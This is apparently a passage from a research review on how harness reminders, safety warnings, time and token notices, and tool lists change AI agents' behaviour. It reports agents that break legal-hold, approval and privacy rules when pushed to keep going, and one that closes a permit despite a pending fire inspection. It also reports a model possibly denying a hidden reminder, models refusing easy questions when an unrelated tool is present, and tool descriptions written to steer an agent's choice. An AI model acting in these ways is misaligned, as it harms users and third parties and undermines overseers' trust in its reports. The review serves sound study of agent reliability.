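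But repetition doesn't always work. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, a coding agent had tools for saving and looking up notes, and the project's instruction files mentioned the tools 32 times. The agent saved at most one note in each of five runs. In another run, the store already contained four relevant notes, but the agent never consulted it in 114 turns. When the harness put the notes directly into the context, the agent began using them within seconds. So if an agent needs a fact, the harness should probably supply it instead of repeating a reminder to look it up.

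### Safety warnings

Some reminders ask the agent to be careful without adding a specific rule. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 12 models in 1,072 simulated jobs. Each model did every job with two versions of the prompt. One told the agent that it was "trusted to operate independently" within the normal scope of its work. The other called actions outside normal operations "rare and strictly prohibited" and added, "You must pay attention to the safety risks of your own actions." The warning is harmless text, but the test was partly hostile because another model played a user who pressed the agent to cut corners.

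Across all models and both prompts, the agent did something unsafe in an average of 47.1% of episodes. The rate was lower with the warning for most models and most types of risk. Two Claude models were below 10% overall, so their rates had little room to fall.

The warning had little effect on failures where the agent relied on misleading information or strayed from its task over several steps. In one task, the agent had to prepare the next status update for a building permit and saw in the records that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. It closed the permit after the user insisted that the existing summary was good enough. A warning against unusual actions is unlikely to prevent this, since updating permits was the agent's normal job.

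The experiment had no neutral prompt, so the gap between the two versions could come from the warning making agents more careful or from the message about trust making them bolder. Jia and colleagues also didn't repeat the warning during a run, so their results can't show whether repeating it would have any further effect.

### Reminders to keep going

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested a harmless message that the harness repeated. They gave four models three tasks that no agent could finish without breaking a documented rule. In the first, the agent had to bring a store of records under its size limit, but a legal hold protected so many records that deleting all the others would still leave the store too large. In the second, the agent had to release a new version of software without the required approval. In the third, it had to send a partner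 a customer list that included people whose data a privacy policy protected. The right response in each case was to stop and report the problem.

In the comparison condition, the agent worked with an existing harness. In the other condition, an extra line in the task told the agent not to leave the job unfinished. Whenever it tried to stop early, the harness told it to look at the request again and "keep going" to the end, up to six times. The share of episodes with a violation doubled, from 29.2% to 58.3% of 192 episodes. The one commercial model among the four went from no violations to 27.1%.

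These rates don't measure how often reminders lead to violations in ordinary work, where most tasks have a permitted solution. The experiment also added the opening line and the repeated message together, so their effects can't be separated. It didn't test a neutral message such as "the session is still open", which might have had some of the same effect, because an agent that cannot end its run gets up to six more chances to break a rule whatever the message says. The ordinary harness already told agents to keep working until the task was complete, so the experiment compared two levels of pressure.

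Lee and colleagues then kept the reminders and added scripted user replies, along with an approval step that did not block violations. Three open models had broken the rules in 68.8% of episodes without a user. The rate was 41.7% with a user who asked the agent to justify each step, and 65.3% with one who wrote "just handle it — I trust you". Lee and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the user asking questions. But their figures give a combined rate of 48% for the other two users, one silent and one who only wrote "Okay, continue", and the difference from 41.7% could well be chance. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the pauses or the approval step, and the clearest harm came from the message that expressed trust.

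### "Proceed without asking"

In July 2026 a Claude Code user found a similar expression of trust in the system prompt. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* reproduces the paragraph, which tells the agent that the user "is not watching in real time" and cannot answer questions, so asking for permission will hold up the work. It continues, "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." It tells the agent to stop only before destructive actions or real changes to the scope of the task.

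Unlike the malware reminder, this paragraph has sensible conditions, but it contains a factual claim that was false in Milco's case. Milco was at the keyboard, had set Claude Code to manual mode, and wanted the agent to ask. An agent told that nobody can answer has good reason to guess when a request is unclear. Milco had been annoyed by unrequested changes for a week and blamed the paragraph for them. That is plausible, but Milco did not compare sessions with and without it.

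The instruction has a legitimate use when the user really is away. In McMillan's unattended sessions, Opus 4.7 sometimes replied to a coding task with a clarifying question, and the run ended without any code. A harness could avoid both problems by checking whether the user is there before telling the model. Milco found the paragraph in two places in the program file, and Claude Code seems to insert it only under certain settings, but those settings evidently did not depend on whether a person was present.

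Milco responded by adding a long counter-instruction to a personal instruction file. It told the agent that the user was watching and should make the technical decisions. The agent then had to choose between two contradictory statements in its context about whether anyone was there.

### Do models hide the reminders they receive?

Milco, using a work account, asked Claude whether its prompt contained the paragraph, and Claude said no. This may have been true. The text was in the program file, so Claude Code could insert it, but it may not have done so in that session.

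In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, usize (2026) sent Claude the question "How are you?" spelled backwards to see whether odd text would trigger an automatic safeguard. In its visible reasoning, Claude wrote that "the ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically". When usize asked about this in the next message, Claude denied that there was a reminder. In a later attempt, its reasoning suggested that the reminder came with an instruction not to let users know about it.

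Claude may have received a reminder and an order to keep it secret. Or the service may have shown the reminder for only one request, as Pydantic's library does by default, so Claude could no longer see it when it denied having one. Or Claude may have made the reminder up, then stayed consistent because the questions kept being worded as if it existed. usize admits that this last explanation can't be ruled out. One test was to see whether Claude would also confirm having a "reversed text reminder", which almost certainly does not exist. But by then the service was switching the account to an older model whenever such a question came up.

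There is not enough evidence so far to show that models conceal reminders, but asking a model is an unreliable way to find out what the harness told it. A log of the exact text sent to the model would settle the question, but for a hosted service only the provider has that log.

### Scope, frequency and conflict

A reminder is safer if it applies only to the decision that prompted it. Luo and colleagues, whose reminders reduced a small coding model's errors, wrote most of them for a single step. After a failed test, for instance, a reminder could tell the model to deal with the failure and then be removed from the context. They argue that a correction meant for one step can affect unrelated decisions if it stays in the context. By contrast, any file read triggered the malware reminder, and its prohibition had no end. One Hacker News commenter suggested checking each file in a side step and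 deleting the exchange if the file was harmless, so that the warning would never reach the agent's later work.

Luo and colleagues then trained the model to act as if it had received the reminders. Without any reminders in its context, the trained model made 222 errors on their test, compared with 446 before training. The training also included thousands of successful coding sessions, so the drop can't be attributed to the reminders alone.

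There is less evidence on frequency, because neither Lee and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues varied the number of repetitions alone. The early omissions McMillan observed suggest that a first reminder after fifteen or twenty steps may come too late. But each repetition gives the model another chance to misread the reminder, and one misreading can end the job if it makes the model refuse. If a model misreads a badly worded reminder 2% of the time, and each reading is independent, an agent that sees the reminder with each of 30 files has a 45% chance of misreading it at least once.

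Conflicting instructions are not always harmful. In some of McMillan's sessions, a second file told the agent not to put comments of that kind inside functions, and this had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the required comment. But the agent could finish the user's task with or without the comment, whereas an agent that obeyed the malware reminder could not do what the user had asked.

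A reminder that agrees with the user's request can also be unsafe. The message in Lee and colleagues' experiment told the agent to do what the user wanted, but this conflicted with a legal hold, an approval rule and a privacy policy elsewhere in the task. Lee and colleagues also tried an instruction that conflicted with nothing, which told the agent to keep a running file of what it was doing and what each decision was based on. With no user present, this lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4% across three models. However, one of the three, gpt-oss-20b, kept the file in all 48 episodes and broke the rules just as often as before.

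## Do timestamps and notices of remaining time or tokens change an agent's work?

Unlike the reminders discussed so far, dates, timestamps and token counts contain no instructions, so the agent has to work out what they mean for its task. Developers have worried most about agents that stop early because they think they are running out of tokens, but the clearest measured harm comes from notices of remaining time. There is little evidence on how dates and timestamps affect agents' work.

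### Context anxiety

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, coined "context anxiety" for a change in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior near its token limit. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model that worries about its token limit, and may cut its work short, even though it has enough tokens.

The main task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the length of the answer is known in advance. Three disks need 7 moves and twelve need 4,095. Six models from 2025 had to write out every move for 30 problems at each of nine sizes.

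A language model searched the reasoning before each answer for anxious statements, meaning remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out, such as "would exceed output limits". As a check, three people labelled 50 of the same reasoning texts. Compared with their consensus, the model wrongly flagged 21% of the texts without anxious statements and missed 20% of those with them. The three people didn't agree very well with each other (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

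After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, Igbinedion and colleagues found that answers with an anxious statement were correct 15.3 percentage points less often. Claude Sonnet 3.7 blamed a lack of space in 73% of its failures and DeepSeek R1 in 66%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 11% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5%.

It would be easy to conclude that telling a model about its token limit makes it fail. The study can't show this, because its prompts contained no token notice at all. The models came up with the worry themselves. Sonnet 4.5 is in fact one of the models that Anthropic trains to read token notices and to persist "until the very end", and it gave up much less often than Sonnet 3.7, which is not among them. (Many other things changed between those two models, so this isn't evidence that notices help.)

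The 15-point gap also doesn't show that worry caused the errors. A model that has lost track of the puzzle may be more likely both to remark that the answer is too long and to get it wrong. Adjusting for the number of disks removes only part of this problem, since attempts at the same size can go very differently. Part of the gap also follows almost by definition. If a model remarks that the answer is too long and then writes only the first fifty moves, the answer is wrong, whatever led to the remark.

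Some of the worries were probably justified, too. Claude models use about 25 tokens per move by the paper's estimate, so the twelve-disk solution takes about 102,000 tokens, more than their limit of 64,000. For DeepSeek R1, the same solution takes about 53,000 of 60,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning if the limit covered both the reasoning and the solution.

Igbinedion and colleagues trace the anxiety to models' poor estimates of how many tokens they have used. They asked each model how many tokens its answer had used. The estimates were 24% too high on average after anxious reasoning and 19% too low otherwise. But the models gave these estimates after answering, so we can't tell whether the misjudgment came before the anxiety.

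They tried to reduce the anxious reasoning with further training. They took correct solutions to puzzles with an even number of disks, discarded those with anxious statements, and trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on the remaining reasoning. On puzzles with seven disks, the share of anxious reasoning fell from 63% to 34%, but the number solved rose only from one to two out of 30. So anxiety did not cause most of the failures on these puzzles. With five disks, the number solved rose from 23 to 25 out of 30.

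Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a second version of the model on the same amount of correct reasoning but left the anxious examples in. It solved only 14 of the 30 five-disk puzzles. This suggests it is worth keeping anxious reasoning out of training data, though the anxious examples may also have been worse in other ways.

An agent can stop early for reasons unrelated to how much context it has left. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that this model sometimes ends a turn with a list of what remains to be done, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. It does so more often when its effort setting, which controls how much it thinks, is low or medium. A developer who sees an agent stop early after a token notice should therefore check whether it also stops early without one.

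### When do models choose to compact?

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) uses the term context anxiety for a different habit, compacting while there is still plenty of space. Most harnesses compact automatically at a fixed threshold. Devoto and colleagues used NOOA, an open harness from NVIDIA that can leave the decision to the model. The model sees a live indicator of how full its context is and can replace any stretch of its history with a summary.

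Letting a model manage its own context can help a lot when space is tight. With a 32,000-token context, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of a set of document research questions when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness compacted for it. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted its own context in only 4% of tasks, while the three other models did so in 42 to 53%.

The standard prompt told the model to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full, and most models waited until about that point. When the researchers removed this instruction, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from about 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token budget. Opus almost never compacted with the instruction but compacted regularly without it, at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

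The usage indicator is part of the standard setup, and the researchers describe removing only the instruction, so the test measures the effect of the rule that came with the number, not the number itself. With only a percentage, a model has to set its own threshold, and three of these models set a low one. It is not clear that this was a mistake. Devoto and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's developers penalized overly long runs during training, which may have trained it to save tokens even when it has plenty.

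Saving tokens this early may lower scores. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the timing instruction than with automatic compaction by the harness. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. The tests had only 90 questions and 22 programming competitions, so part of the gap may be chance. Because the comparison is with automatic compaction, it also does not measure the effect of the timing instruction itself.

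Another study suggests that frequent compaction hurts an agent's performance, but not severely. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé gave an agent 24 hours for each of ten machine learning competitions. With a context of a million tokens, 57.5% of 40 runs earned a medal. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, 50% did. Under that limit, the harness compacted the context 9.5 times per run on average, discarding about three quarters of it each time. The difference of three medal-winning runs could easily be due to chance.

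Devoto and colleagues also warned agents when the context was nearly full, and here Opus behaved much more like an agent with context anxiety in the original sense. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it usually responded to the first warning by giving its final answer. It could have compacted its context and continued, as the other models mostly did, but it rarely did so. The warning was relevant, because an agent that exceeded the limit lost its oldest messages and could fail the task. The researchers did not run the same tasks without the warning, so Opus may have been ready to give some of those answers anyway.

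### Notices of elapsed time and idle processors

Brilliantov and colleagues compared runs with and without notices. Their agent, which ran on the open model GLM 5.2, entered old competitions from the website Kaggle, where it had to explore data, train models and submit predictions. Its main score was the percentage of human competitors it beat. The original prompt stated the time limit, a tool gave the time left on request, and the harness also reported it whenever the agent ended a turn.

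The researchers also added a brief message about elapsed time at 25, 50, 75 and 90% of the limit. When CPU or GPU use fell below 50%, they sent a message encouraging the agent to use the hardware better, at most once every five minutes. They tested the time messages alone, but tested the hardware messages only in runs that also had the time messages.

| Notice added | Test | Human entries beaten, without → with | Difference (95% interval) | Runs with a medal, without → with |
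|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 29 competitions, 24 hours | 69.3% → 63.9% | −5.5 points (−10.7 to −0.7) | 59.4% → 48.9% |
| Idle processor, on top of elapsed time | 14 competitions, 12 hours | 58.8% → 51.1% | −7.8 points (−13.9 to −1.7) | 40.3% → 30.4% |

Both notices seem to have made the agent perform worse. The time notices also lowered the score of the best submission in each run, from 71.2% to 66.0%, so the agent was finding worse solutions and not just picking the wrong one at the end.

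Such a large effect from four short messages in 24 hours is a reason for caution. The researchers tested many changes to the harness without correcting for the number of comparisons, and one end of the first interval is close to zero. But the medal rate was higher without the time notices in eight competitions and lower in just one. In a separate test with sessions of at most six hours, each aimed at a single submission, the notices made hardly any difference (56.6% without and 56.0% with).

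Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that unexpected messages distract the agent. They had no placebo message, so the content could equally be the cause. An agent that learns that a quarter of its time has gone might settle on a method too soon, though it has 18 hours left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) has a control that would help separate these explanations. In its simulated negotiations, some agents see the remaining time at every turn, while others see only a repeated reminder of the original total. In the much shorter tasks that Nabi and colleagues used, a token countdown and a neutral line gave nearly the same results.

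Information about the remaining time seems to have helped when the agent requested it and hurt when the harness sent it unprompted, so knowing the time was apparently not the problem. In a version without tools for background jobs, the agent beat 70.5% of human entries when it had a tool for checking the time left and 65.3% when it did not. However, the tool also reported on the hardware, and the intervals for the two results overlap slightly, so the contrast is only suggestive.

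Asking for the time is probably less disruptive than receiving a notice, because an agent asks when it has a decision to make, such as whether to start another training run. A notice at the 50% mark may arrive while the agent is fixing a bug.

Another problem with the idle-processor notice is that low use is often normal. A job that keeps the graphics processor busy may leave most of the main processor idle, and both can be idle while the agent reads its results. The five-minute minimum between notices allows up to 144 of them in a 12-hour session. The notices also encourage a particular change, so an agent that takes them seriously may start a larger job just to use more of the machine.

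### Does the date change the answers?

Many open models have a chat template that inserts today's date into the system prompt of each request. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested how this affects six models' answers on multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, instruction following and programming. None of the tasks depended on the date. The researchers had the models always choose the most likely next token, so identical prompts gave identical answers and only the date could cause a difference.

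Changing the date from one random day in 2024 to 2026 to another changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The overall score moved by only about 2 points because most of these changes cancelled out. On a test of 96 questions, this would mean about six changed results, perhaps four in one direction and two in the other. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of results, about as many as changing the number of prompts processed together.

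The effect seems to have little to do with what the dates mean. January 1, 1970, which a computer with a broken clock might report, affected accuracy no differently from other dates. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with every date in 2024 and found no trend over the year and no date that was consistently better. A given date moved the scores of any two models in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. For the one model they checked, rewording the system prompt in six ways caused as much variation in accuracy as changing the date.

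Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also report differences of up to 14 points on mathematics problems, but that is the gap between the best and worst dates in a year, and chance alone would make such a gap large. More usefully, they found that the date had a larger effect when the model reasoned step by step, because one different word early on can change everything after it.

By this logic, an agent that writes thousands of words over many steps should diverge at least as much. But neither study tested agents, and there seems to be no controlled test of whether the date changes how much work an agent does. Zahran and colleagues found that answers differed in length by 5 to 27% on average between two dates, depending on the model. They don't report that any kind of date made answers shorter, so these differences are not evidence of lower effort.

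Researchers who test other harness messages should keep the date the same across runs. If they run the agent with a reminder on Monday and without it on Tuesday, the results of some tasks will change because of the date alone. None of the eleven evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues checked fixes the date by default.

### Do agents notice how much time has passed?

Timestamps on messages show an agent how much time has passed, which can matter a great deal when it decides whether to reuse an earlier answer. If a user asks for a share price and asks again after lunch, the agent should look it up a second time, but it can repeat its first answer if the question was about the radius of the Earth.

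Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built a test of this decision from 1,864 conversations in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again, and each has three versions, with a short, medium or long time gap before the question. At least five people judged what the agent should do in each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where people clearly preferred one option.

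Each of the 18 models was scored on the average of two rates: how often it decided correctly when people wanted a new tool call, and how often it did when they didn't. An agent that always calls the tool or never calls it would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with them.

With timestamps, most models called the tool more often whether or not the old result was out of date. Ideally, timestamps would lead to more calls when the result is out of date and fewer when it isn't. The timestamps seem to have acted as a general cue that things might have changed. The models also made more calls in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, perhaps because they used the number of turns as a rough measure of the result's age.

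When Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time directly, the models improved little, so subtraction was not the difficulty. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp, which suggests that the models mostly did not take timestamps into account. A general reminder to "Be aware of the time elapsed" had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on human choices produced large gains in the small open models tested.

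This is fairly good evidence about the models of 2025, but current models may do much better, and the test covers only a single decision at the end of a scripted conversation. *ChronoState* (2026) gives the model the elapsed time through a hidden input instead of as text in the prompt, but it also leaves out the full agent loop. How timestamps affect an agent during hours of real work is still unknown.

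### When is a notice useful?

A notice of remaining time or tokens is useful if the agent can use it to decide what to do next. For this, the agent needs some idea of how much time or how many tokens its next step will take, and at least two options that use different amounts.

Time often meets both conditions in machine learning work. If the last training run took two hours and three hours remain, the agent can fit in another run of the same size but not one twice as long. Brilliantov and colleagues have some evidence that agents plan this way. Runs with different time limits had nearly identical prompts, but their results at the same hour differed considerably, which suggests that the agent adapted its strategy to the total time allowed. An agent that can run commands can also check the time on its own. *AgentTime* (2026), which evaluates whether agents work for a requested length of time,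 lets them use their normal tools and doesn't treat their statements about time as evidence of an internal clock.

Token use is harder to plan, because a model doesn't count tokens as it writes, and the estimates in Igbinedion and colleagues' study were off by about a fifth even when made afterward. Regular counts from the harness can make up for this. If the count goes from 21,400 to 38,400 after the agent reads a log file, the agent can estimate that a similar file will use about 17,000 tokens. That is a good reason to search the next file for the relevant lines instead of reading all of it if 20,000 tokens remain, but not if 160,000 do.

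Some of Anthropic's notices are meant for this kind of planning. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives the model an advisory token budget for a whole task, including its reasoning and tool results. The model sees a countdown as it works, so that it can pace itself and finish in an orderly way. This is plausible, but *Task budgets* reports no measurements. The routine notices that some Claude models get after every tool call less obviously help with planning, because many arrive when the model still has plenty of tokens left.

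A notice of remaining time or tokens is also hard to use if the agent doesn't know what happens when they run out. If the harness will end the run, an agent with 3,000 tokens left should save its work and write its answer. If the harness will compact the context and let the agent continue, the agent should perhaps note what it will need afterward and keep working. An agent that sees only "3,000 tokens remaining" can't tell which will happen, and could easily stop when it still had hours of useful work ahead.

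## Does the tool list affect answers that need no tool?

A tool list describes what an agent can do with its tools but seldom covers what the agent may do without them. The model has to infer this, as it must infer what will happen when its tokens run out. Some models wrongly infer that they need a tool to answer, and stop answering questions they could easily answer from memory. The list's length, order and wording also affect what an agent does. Nearly all the evidence comes from harmless text, though some researchers wrote tool descriptions to promote a tool.

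### The same question with and without a tool

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions from ten fields, once with no tool and once with a tool from the same field that could not help answer the question. For example, the models had to name the layer of the atmosphere that contains most weather, and the tool looked up the current weather in a city. The prompts did not tell the models whether to use the tool.

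The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with one. The last column of the table shows the results when the system prompt also stated that tools are optional.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Called the unneeded tool | Correct, unneeded tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
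| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite lost about three quarters of its answers but rarely called the tool. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It was right not to call the tool, since a weather report wouldn't help identify the instrument, but it also declined to answer the question. Flash-Lite would therefore score very well on a test that only checks whether models avoid calling irrelevant tools.

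It is less clear how many of the other models' failures had the same cause. Flash-Lite failed on 383 questions and called the tool on only 39, so at least 344 of its failures came without a call. At least 106 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 203 failures also came without a call. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 172 times and called the tool 130 times, so most of its failures could have followed a call. Llama called the tool more often than it failed, so all of its failures could have followed a call. But it also answered only 35% of a separate set of questions that did need the tool, although it called the tool every time, so it may have been bad at turning a tool's output into an answer.

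Paturi and colleagues think that models read a tool's function as a limit on what they may answer. They point out that the models did worst in fields where the tool's function was closest to the question, such as a tool for definite integrals and a question about an indefinite one. There the median model answered 37% correctly. A unit converter is also very close to the question of how many metres are in a kilometre, though, and that field had the highest median, 91%. (A converter can more or less answer that question, so a needless call may have done no harm.)

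The experiment had no control with a tool from an unrelated field, such as a currency converter offered with the question about the anemometer, so we can't tell whether the models reacted to the particular tool or to having any tool at all. Two of the six models had almost no trouble, including one with only 20 billion parameters, so the problem seems to depend on how developers train a model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may not have the problem.

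In a further test, the conversation already contained a question that needed the tool, a call to the tool and an answer. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but failed on 232 questions they had answered before. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, since each model saw each question only once per condition, but the original loss is far too large and one-sided to be explained that way.

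Models can also make the opposite mistake. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, another 2026 paper, describes models that call tools they don't need because they misjudge what they already know. Training that corrected this misjudgment cut tool use by 82.8% and improved accuracy. The paper attributes the overuse partly to training that rewards only a correct final answer and so doesn't discourage unnecessary calls.

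### Telling the model that tools are optional

Paturi and colleagues tested what they call a scope-aware instruction, which told models that the availability of their tools "does not limit your general knowledge". It also told them to use a tool only when the question required it, and otherwise to answer directly without refusing. With this instruction, the average for questions with an unneeded tool rose from 63.5% to 88.0%. Llama gained the most, at 45.6 points.

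They describe the instruction as one sentence, but the version they print has four, which they did not test separately. The explicit order not to refuse may have caused much of the effect. They also did not test a placebo instruction. The irrelevant sentence in Nabi and colleagues' budget experiment made a difference of about 7 points, so a placebo effect could hardly explain gains of 28 to 46 points, but it could matter for the small changes in GPT-OSS and Grok.

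The instruction also made some models less accurate on questions that did require the tool. GPT-OSS called the tool for 94.4% of these questions without the instruction and 72.4% with it, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, although it called the tool as often as before, so fewer tool calls can't explain its drop.

The instruction helped two other models even on questions that required the tool, raising Llama's accuracy from 35.0% to 87.2% and Flash-Lite's from 78.8% to 95.8%. Average accuracy on these questions across all six models rose from about 80% to 88%. A developer should therefore check whether a model has the problem before adding the instruction. The check takes only a few dozen questions, asked with and without the tools.

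### How many tools should the agent see?

Real agents often have far more than one tool, many of them from outside developers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer and can click and type or call one of 158 tools. The harness normally shows only the tools for the application in use. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper also tested showing all the tools at once and shuffling the normal list.

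| Tools shown | Success where a tool helps (250 tasks) | Success where no tool helps (111 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Current application's, in alphabetical order | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| All 158 | 18.0% | 9.9% |
| Current application's, shuffled | 24.7% | 18.0% |

With the unfiltered list of all 158 tools, the agent completed 18.0% of the tasks suited to tools, down from 24.9% with a shorter list. The share of these tasks that it completed using a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%, so the longer list seems to have made it use its tools less. It also averaged 8.8 steps per task instead of 11.4, perhaps because it gave up sooner or because the long context ended some runs. Its 18.0% completion rate was still almost three times the rate with no tools.

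The 158 tool descriptions did no measurable harm on tasks that no tool would have made more efficient. In Paturi and colleagues' test, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a third fewer answers when it had one unneeded tool. Perhaps a desktop agent is less likely to treat a task as outside its job because it can always click and type.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar drop in tool use by an agent for a cloud service. As the tool list grew, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8.0% to 19.0%. The model also chose wrong tools and wrote invalid calls more often. The tool descriptions were long (120 tools took up more than 166,000 tokens for some models), so the amount of text may have contributed as much to these problems as the number of tools.

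A few unneeded tools may do little harm. *Eta Given Delta*, also from 2026, tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks where the most useful tool read a program's logs. Removing two other groups of tools, for team chat and project plans, did not significantly change accuracy, while removing the log reader clearly lowered it. But with only 25 runs per model and condition, the test could easily have missed a 20-point difference.

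Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tried to fit the length of the list to the request. A simple text-matching program ranks all the tools by how well they match the request. A second program goes down the ranking and decides after each tool whether to stop or include another. It learns by trial and error, with a reward of log₂(N/K) if it stops with the right tool among K tools from a catalogue of N, and zero otherwise. With 370 tools, the reward for including the right one is 8.5 in a list of one, 6.2 in a list of five, and 2.9 in a list of fifty. The reward is smaller for longer lists because a random list of the same length would be more likely to include the right tool.

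Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to pick exactly one tool for each of 120 requests. When the right tool was on the list, Claude picked it 93.1% of the time from the adaptive lists, which averaged 2.2 tools, and 87.1% of the time from a fixed list of five. The gap was wider on 23 harder requests, where the ranking put the right tool between second and fifth place (76.8% with the adaptive lists and 60.9% with the fixed list).

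These percentages exclude requests for which the list lacked the right tool, which happened more often with the adaptive lists (23% of requests against 16%). When every request is counted, the fixed five did slightly better, with 88 correct (73.3%) against 86 (71.7%). Even on the harder requests, the fixed five led to the right choice 14 times and the adaptive lists about 11 times.

The two percentages for Claude's choices also cover different requests. The adaptive lists probably included the right tool mainly when it was easy to identify, which would make Claude look more accurate. A fairer comparison uses the 78 requests where the right tool ranked first, since both lists contained it. Claude chose correctly in 96.2% of these with the adaptive lists and 94.9% with the fixed five, a difference of one request. This experiment shows that adaptive lists can save space with little loss in performance,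 but it is weak evidence that a list of five tools makes Claude more likely to choose the wrong one.

An earlier paper, *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026), used the same measure to argue that an agent shown all 58 tools in a catalogue is in a "collapse zone". The measure is zero in that case because a random choice of 58 tools out of 58 also includes the right one. But the measure describes how selective the filter is, and an agent with no filter could still choose well.

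### Does it matter which tool comes first?

Shuffling the tools in the OSWorld-MCP test raised Gemini's overall success rate from 20.5% to 22.7%. Almost all of the gain came from the 111 tasks that no tool made more efficient, where the agent completed about 20 instead of 11. Jia, Liao and colleagues suggest that the agent may pick up other ways to solve a task from the order of the tool descriptions. The gain could also be due to chance, because they tested shuffling with one model, which chose its actions partly at random.

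The evidence is much stronger when several tools do the same job. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools. The model used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, sometimes calling both. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) found that two small OpenAI models chose the first of two identical tools more often than the second, by about 72 percentage points.

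Even a single model's position preference can reverse between studies. In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. But in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found that the same model always picked the first of two tools for placing an order when only the tools' names differed. The studies used different tasks and settings, and it isn't clear which difference reversed the preference.

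The order of the tools seems to matter mainly when the model has no better basis for choosing. Li and colleagues offered five models two email tools, one of which could also send a copy to another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked the first-listed tool in 81 to 100% of trials. But all five models picked the tool that could send a copy in every valid trial where the request asked for one, even when that tool was listed second.

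The choice between equivalent tools may still matter to the user, for example if one charges more or sends data to another company. Researchers need to control for the order in which the tools are listed. *BiasBusters* (2025), which tests for bias among interchangeable tools, runs each request five times and rotates the list so that every tool appears in every position.

### How descriptions attract calls

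Faghih and colleagues also changed the description of one of two otherwise identical tools and compared how often models used each one correctly. They ran every comparison in both orders, so models' preference for the first tool cancels out. A ratio of 2 in the table means the model used the edited tool twice as often as the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
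| A usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| A longer version of the same description | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| A claim to be the most effective function, to call "whenever possible" | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| All of these, plus claims about users and endorsement | 12.19 | 11.22 |

An honest developer might make any of the first three edits. The protocol's own guidance recommends usage examples, and many tools really are actively maintained. A harness developer could have a good reason to tell a model to use a particular tool whenever possible, for example because the harness's file editor is safer than typing commands. Only the invented endorsements and unsupported claims of superiority are clearly advertising.

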